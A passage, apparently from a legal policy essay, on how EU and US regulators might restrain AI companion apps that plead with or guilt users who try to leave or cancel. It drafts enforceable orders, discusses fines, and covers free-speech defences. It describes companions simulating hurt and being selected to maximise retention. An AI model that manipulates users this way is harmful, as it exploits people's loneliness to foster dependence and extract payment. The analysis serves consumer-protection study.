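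It is uncertain whether a companion's replies are part of an "interface". EU law elsewhere defines an online interface broadly enough to include a whole app, and a company that decides how its companion answers a cancellation is arguably "operating" the app in a manipulative way. The company would reply that an interface is the set of screens and buttons through which people use a service, and that a conversation is the service itself. The authority has the better argument when the reply appears during cancellation, because the reply then serves the same purpose as an "Are you sure?" pop-up. The company's reading is more natural for a remark in the middle of an ordinary chat.

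The word "otherwise" is another possible problem, because it may imply that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of distorting *economic* behaviour. On that reading, an authority would still have to find an economic decision, and Article 10 would protect a dependent user of a free app less than its opening words suggest.

The accompanying blacklist would avoid much of this argument because its ten practices would be unfair in all circumstances. According to an Italian report on a leaked draft, the European Commission's list includes constantly pressuring consumers to change a choice they have already made, and presenting refusal of an offer as a mistake. A companion that pleaded every time the user pressed "cancel" would probably be applying constant pressure, though one sad message after a cancellation might not be enough. The draft also lists misleading notifications that imply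 someone has contacted the user. If a chatbot counts as "someone", a notification such as "Luna is waiting for you" might qualify.

The Commission could add digital practices to the list without new legislation. An entry for simulated distress when a user leaves would give a far clearer rule than a dispute over the word "interface". Sibony and colleagues welcome this power to update the list but think it should also cover the offline practices.

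### The rules on addictive design

Article 17 of the proposal deals with addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before the DFA and the EU KIDS Act. The article covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports, "certain AI interactions". Press accounts of the draft, including 张's, describe these interactions as involving AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep people engaged. Article 17 would therefore apply to conversation more clearly than Article 10 does.

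Its main remedy is an off switch. This suits the guilt-inducing messages, which the company can remove while leaving the companion intact. It makes less sense if the addictive feature is the affection, since a user who turned that off would have little of the product left.

An off switch also helps only if people use it. Suppose 30% of the invented app's users turned the messages off. If those users were typical, the number of extra dependent users would fall from 8,000 to 5,600. If only 10% of the people at risk turned them off, the number would be 7,200. If the messages were off by default and a typical 30% of users turned them on, it would be 2,400. The default matters more than having a switch, because a person who is becoming dependent may be especially reluctant to turn the messages off.

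Domínguez de Olazábal finds the proposal too weak for this reason. The Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet 58% of respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people come to resent. She also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence for manipulation that other provisions already forbid. Lawmakers could prevent that by stating that compliance with Article 17 does not make a practice fair.

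According to Sibony and colleagues, the proposed Article 29 bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, whether or not it involves interface design. It might therefore stop a companion from begging its user not to turn off its emotional features, which seems a clear example of such conduct.

Other critics think the rules go too far. The think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category" and says the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. This criticism of the wording is fair, because neither word specifies how much use is too much. But a regulator doesn't need a recognised disorder to act, because a randomised test can measure dependence without a diagnosis.

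CERRE argues that badly designed rules could remove what people like about potentially addictive features. A daily message may comfort one user and trap another. An off switch lets each user decide, which is the best argument for the Commission's choice. That choice seems right for features with mixed effects, but much too lenient for a message whose only function is to make leaving harder.

Large technology companies object to the DFA as a whole. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in submissions before the proposal that EU law already addresses these harms. They may well be right about pressure on users who try to cancel. But the UCPD does not cover a free user whose dependence never affects a purchase, and the AI Act covers that user only if the harm is significant.

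### The proposal on minors

The EU KIDS Act proposal goes further than the DFA because it would limit how companies design companions. Its ban on simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependencies clearly covers conversation. Unlike the AI Act, it sets no threshold of significant harm. An authority could compare two versions of a companion to see which makes more minors dependent, regardless of what the companion said to each child.

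Before the Commission published the proposal, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* reported on a draft that would restrict access to chatbots for children under 15. An age limit would be simpler to describe than rules on what a companion may say, but it would depend on age checks that have often failed and would not protect 16-year-olds.

The duty on relationships would apply to companions accessible to minors, so labelling an app "18+" would not necessarily exempt it. If teenagers could easily sign up for the invented app, the company might have to redesign the companion or introduce effective age checks. Most companies would probably choose age checks, because a redesign would also change the product for the adults who pay for it. Those adults would then have to rely on the DFA's off switch and the general rules.

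## Writing an order that can be enforced

A regulator who wins the case against the guilt-inducing messages still needs an order that engineers can follow and a judge can enforce. Such an order is harder to write for an AI companion than for most products, because the company may replace the model a few weeks after the order takes effect.

### What LabMD requires

The FTC ordered LabMD, a laboratory that had exposed patients' details, to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order would have lasted at least 20 years. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit struck it down because, as Judge Tjoflat wrote, it contained "no prohibitions".

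Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining a hearing. The FTC accuses LabMD of leaving out some security measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. The order gives the judge no basis for choosing between them, so the FTC can't prove a violation by the "clear and convincing" evidence that contempt requires. If the judge ordered *x* anyway, then *y*, then *z*, the court would end up running the business. Tjoflat thought a narrower order might have been upheld, one that required LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs.

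Courts are strict about wording partly because the penalties are severe. In 2018, a company that violated a final FTC order could owe up to $41,484 per violation, and adjustments for inflation have since raised the maximum to more than $53,000.

An order that said "Do not foster emotional dependence" would fail at the same hearing. The FTC would produce a chat in which the companion wrote "I missed you today", and one psychologist would call that fostering dependence while another would call it friendly. The company might also break the order after removing everything the FTC had objected to, because 1.6% of the invented app's users become dependent without the messages. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports a request for both a specific ban and a vague one. The ban on offering ChatGPT to minors is specific, but a judge would have to decide what counts as a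 guardrail to enforce the ban on developing models without third-party guardrails.

The LabMD ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it used the practice, so the maker of an app with users in Florida could choose the Eleventh Circuit, which covers those three states. A company that settles can agree to vaguer duties, though the FTC would face the same problem of vagueness if it later tried to enforce them.

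### A ban on named messages

The first possible clause follows the sentence in which the regulator pleaded the practice:

> When an adult user signals that they want to end a conversation, cancel a subscription or delete an account, the company must not cause or allow its companion to send a message that blames the user or portrays the companion as hurt by their leaving.

This names the act to stop, so it should satisfy *LabMD*. The order should exempt a fictional scene that the user has clearly asked to continue.

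After each model update, an independent assessor can repeat the farewell audit. If 3,000 simulated goodbyes produce no banned messages, the true rate of such messages is probably below 1 in 1,000. The assessor should include accounts with months of stored memories, since the companion may respond differently to long-standing users than to new ones.

A company can't guarantee that a language model will never violate the order, however. If each of the app's 2 million users said goodbye once a day, a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 2,000 violations a day and a maximum penalty of more than $100 million for each day. No judge would impose that, but a company can fairly object to an order it cannot obey. A better draft would require a filter that checks each reply to a goodbye before the user sees it, and would allow a small rate of mistakes.

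The company could easily evade the clause by switching to the "one more thing" message, which the clause does not cover. It could also have the companion mention its loneliness shortly before the user normally logs off, or send the reproach as a notification the next morning. Paradot's picture of a blank face contained no words. The FTC could ask for a longer list, but only after users had started receiving the new messages.

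### A ban on selecting replies that stop people leaving

The second clause deals with how the company chooses replies:

> The company must not train, instruct or select its companion's replies to a user who is trying to leave based on whether those replies make users stay, return or keep paying.

This would cover a system that finds a different appeal for each user. It would leave the company free to study renewals for other purposes, such as setting prices. To satisfy *LabMD*, the order should list the forbidden measures, including how many minutes users stay in the chat after saying goodbye and how often they start to cancel but don't finish.

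Outsiders can't check this clause by talking to the companion, so with each update the company would have to give the assessor its reward signals, its persona instructions and the results of any test that compared replies to a goodbye. Behaviour can still provide a warning. If users stay for 40 seconds after saying goodbye to the new version, compared with 16 seconds when the reply is a neutral farewell, the assessor has a reason to ask how the company trained the new version.

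The main way to evade the clause is to use a substitute measure. A company could train 20 versions on users' ratings alone, then release the one with the most renewals. Renewals would not be part of any reward signal, but the company would still have selected for them. The clause therefore has to cover decisions about which version to release, as well as models the company buys from a supplier.

A companion's old behavior might also persist even if the company isn't trying to evade the order. If the company trains a new model on last year's conversations, the model may plead with users because last year's companion did. That would violate the first clause but not the second.

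### A duty to test, with a limit on dependence

The third clause sets a result and leaves the method to the company:

> Before giving an updated companion to all users, the company must compare it for three months with a version that answers every goodbye neutrally, using 100,000 randomly chosen users in each group. It must show that the update increases emotional dependence by less than 0.2 percentage points.

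The limit applies to the difference between the groups, since the overall rate could rise just because lonelier people had signed up. "Show" has to mean that the whole 95% interval for that difference lies below 0.2 percentage points. With groups of this size and a rate of about 1.6% in both, the margin of error is 0.11 points, so the measured difference would have to be below 0.09. A harmless companion would pass about 19 times in 20, while one that sent the original messages, which add 0.4 points, would almost never pass.

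If the company only had to report a measured difference below 0.2, it could run a small test and hope to pass by chance. With 10,000 users per group, a companion that really added 0.4 points would pass about one time in seven. Requiring the whole interval to be below the limit prevents this, but it would be unworkable for a small company, because a harmless companion would fail a test of that size about four times in five.

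The clause's great advantage is that it produces a compliance result for each update. But a three-month wait would delay repairs, so the order should exempt urgent safety fixes. The company could evade the limit by testing light users who rarely need to say goodbye. It could also make both versions equally possessive during ordinary conversation, in which case dependence might double in both groups while the difference between them stayed at zero. To prevent both, the order would have to specify the questionnaire, the threshold and a saved version of the companion to compare against, and let an outsider choose the users.

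The clause sets a numerical limit, which a court might accept as a clear standard, but it doesn't name any act to stop. The company would describe it as another programme for a judge to supervise. A limit of 0.2 points would also permit up to 4,000 extra dependent users in an app of this size, which the FTC might not want to endorse.

| Clause | Check after a model update | Easiest evasion | Main legal risk |
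|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named messages | Simulated goodbyes from old and new accounts | Different words, or the same words at another time | Restricts speech by its content |
| Ban on selecting replies that stop people leaving | Inspection of reward signals, instructions and release decisions | A substitute measure that rises with renewals | Argument over what a decision was based on |
| Duty to test, with a limit | Randomised comparison | Both versions made more possessive | Sets a result without naming an act to stop |

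The best order would combine the two bans and still require the test results to be reported, but set no limit on them. The first ban covers inherited habits, and the second covers new wording. If the test still showed extra dependence, the FTC would have evidence to support a request to change the order.

### Abrupt withdrawal and new owners

A narrow order that removes only the messages has a good reason behind it, which is that users keep their companion. Shutting down the invented app would take a companion away from about 40,000 dependent users, although the messages made only 8,000 of them dependent. The evidence on how much such a loss hurts comes mostly from users' own accounts, such as those of Replika users who described something like grief. The FTC has sometimes made companies delete whole models, as in its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum over facial recognition, and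 deleting a companion's model could make a character disappear overnight.

A regulator who needs to change or remove a character should therefore require advance notice, a way to save old conversations and a plain farewell. Character.ai offered some of this when it entered bankruptcy. According to *An Update on Character.ai*, the company intended to warn subscribers before any change that affected paid features, and users could export their data. The company should stop the guilt-inducing messages at once, since ending them requires no such transition.

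Character.ai's bankruptcy also shows why an order has to bind later owners. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, brand and models on 2 December with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale covers 21 million user accounts and that state regulators have objected to it ahead of a December court hearing.

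In October, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer of Character.ai could reverse its restrictions on minors' access to some features, because the company had adopted them voluntarily (Illinois Attorney General, *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY*, 2026). Character.ai's chief executive says the new owner is committed to its safety standards, but only an enforceable order or sale condition would hold the owner to that commitment. The FTC's order against LabMD covered "successors and assigns" and required 30 days' notice of a sale, and an order against a companion company should do the same. Buyers in bankruptcy usually ask for assets free of earlier claims, so a regulator should raise the buyer's obligations before the judge approves the sale.

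### Refunds in the United States

A company's first violation of Section 5 normally carries no fine. Until 2021 the FTC could recover money by asking a federal judge for refunds along with an injunction. The Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the power to seek a "permanent injunction" does not include the power to seek money.

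To get refunds, the FTC now has to win an order in its own proceedings, wait for any appeals to end and then sue under the "dishonest or fraudulent" standard. The company would argue that a sad message is neither dishonest nor fraudulent. The FTC could answer that the company knew the companion would not be hurt but went on claiming otherwise to keep people paying. That answer is reasonable, but no court has applied the standard to anything similar.

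At $300,000 a month, the extra subscriptions come to $3.6 million a year. No one can tell from the company's test which 20,000 people paid because of the messages. The fairest solution is probably to offer refunds to everyone who started to cancel, received a message and kept paying, even though some of them changed their minds for other reasons. A court can also award damages, but putting a price on dependence would be much harder.

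The FTC can act more quickly on subscriptions under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Act lets the FTC seek refunds and penalties without winning an order first. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. A cancel button that works after one sad message from the companion may still be "simple", so the FTC would want evidence that the companion sent several pleas before the cancellation went through.

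One advantage of litigating a case rather than settling it is that, once the FTC rules a practice unfair, it can seek penalties from any other company that knows of the ruling and does the same thing.

### Fines in the European Union

European authorities can fine a company for a first infringement. In coordinated cross-border cases, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the DFA proposal would keep those national levels and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

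Fines at these percentages can be smaller than the profit from the practice. Suppose 400,000 of the invented app's users subscribe. The 20,000 extra subscriptions then supply 5% of its revenue, so a fine of 4% of a year's turnover would be less than the company earned from the messages that year in the same countries. A fine of 6% would exceed the gain from one year but not from two. Member states may set higher maximums, and a company that ran the messages for several years should face a higher maximum.

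The proposal would also make any breach of its new digital rules automatically unfair. An authority would then not have to prove that anyone's decision changed before fining a company that failed to provide the off switch for addictive features. The UCPD already entitles consumers harmed by an unfair practice to compensation and, where relevant, to a price reduction or an end to the contract.

### Are a companion's replies protected speech?

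An American company would argue that an order about what its companion may write violates the First Amendment. The best-known ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

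The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other judges. Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms.

The argument for protection relies on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court gave video games full First Amendment protection and struck down a California ban on selling violent ones to minors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as protected editorial judgement. Techdirt concludes that design choices make language models "legally indistinguishable" from games and social media. The comparison with games fits companions well, because a jealous character in an app resembles one in a game.

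*Moody* helps the company less than this suggests. The majority expressly left open how to treat feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and don't apply the company's own standards. A system that picks whichever goodbye message keeps a user subscribed looks much more like such a feed than like an editor.

A regulator can also reply that the order concerns commercial conduct. Courts give less protection to speech that proposes a transaction, and none if it is misleading. A plea that appears after a subscriber presses "cancel" serves to keep the subscription going, so it plausibly counts as commercial speech. The same words to someone going to bed are harder to classify, so an order limited to cancellations would be much easier to defend. But it would not cover many of the goodbyes in the company's test, and it might leave much of the dependence unaddressed.

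The wording that best satisfies *LabMD* is therefore the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. A ban on named messages specifies exactly what the company must stop, but it forbids particular content. The ban on selecting replies for retention is safer, because the companion could still say anything the company had not selected to keep people using it. If the FTC could have only one clause, it should probably choose that one, even though compliance would take more work to check.

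Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act offers a separate defence, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It fits a companion badly because the company's own model writes the replies, though it fits better where a user wrote the character's instructions. Accusearch raised this defence when the FTC sued it over phone records. The Tenth Circuit rejected the defence because the company had helped to develop the unlawful content by asking researchers to obtain it. A company that trains its companion to resist users' goodbyes has contributed at least as much to the content of those replies.

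### The "kidvid" warning

Critics of broad unfairness powers often cite the FTC's 1978 proposal on children's television adverts, known as "kidvid". The FTC based the proposal on the idea that such advertising was "immoral, unscrupulous, and unethical" and on a general policy of protecting children. Congress cut off the agency's funding and barred it from using unfairness to make rules on children's advertising. Tjoflat traces the 1980 letter, and so the modern three-part test, to this episode.

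Critics worry that officials will call a pleasure harmful because they disapprove of it. That is a serious objection to an order against affectionate companions in general, and to the clause limiting dependence, which would have a government agency decide how much attachment is too much. It is a weaker objection to the two bans. The kidvid proposal covered a whole industry and rested on moral judgement, while the case against the invented app concerns one company's practice and a measured injury. Adults could keep their companions, including the clingy ones, and the bans would only make it easier to leave. Still, Congress could react badly again if the FTC lost its first case or began with an app that many people love.

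### The FTC's proposal on steering

A draft FTC policy on steering AI outputs could complicate an order to change what a companion says. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 7 July, is about deception. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the FTC thinks that steering a model towards an undisclosed objective may deceive consumers, because they reasonably expect an AI system to try to answer truthfully and accurately.

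The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The FTC did not say whether or when it would adopt the statement, and it does not appear to have adopted it since. Even a final version would not have the force of law, as ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) points out.

Critics have responded harshly. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the whole statement, calling it a "legally unsupported" expansion of the agency's authority. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. ZwillGen argues that every model is the product of design choices,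 so there is no neutral state for a company to steer it away from.

The draft would probably not conflict with an order against the guilt-inducing messages. A companion's claim to be hurt is false, so removing it makes the output more accurate. The FTC's theory could even support the case, because a company that trains a companion to prevent cancellations is steering it towards an objective that users don't know about. The FTC would also be unlikely to accuse a company of deception for obeying its own order.

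A conflict is more likely if an order changes the companion's general manner. ZwillGen gives the example of a developer who trains a model to stop flattering users. Under the draft, it is unclear whether that counts as preventing inaccuracy or as overriding what users want. An order to make a companion less affectionate would raise the same question.

State orders are also more open to legal challenge than federal ones. The FTC describes Colorado's AI law in its announcement as "impliedly preempted", or overridden by federal law, where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A company facing a state injunction could make the same argument, although a non-binding statement about deception is a weak basis for overriding a state court. The draft also lets companies avoid deception by disclosing their aims, so a company under a state order could tell users at sign-up that its companion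 will not try to stop them leaving.
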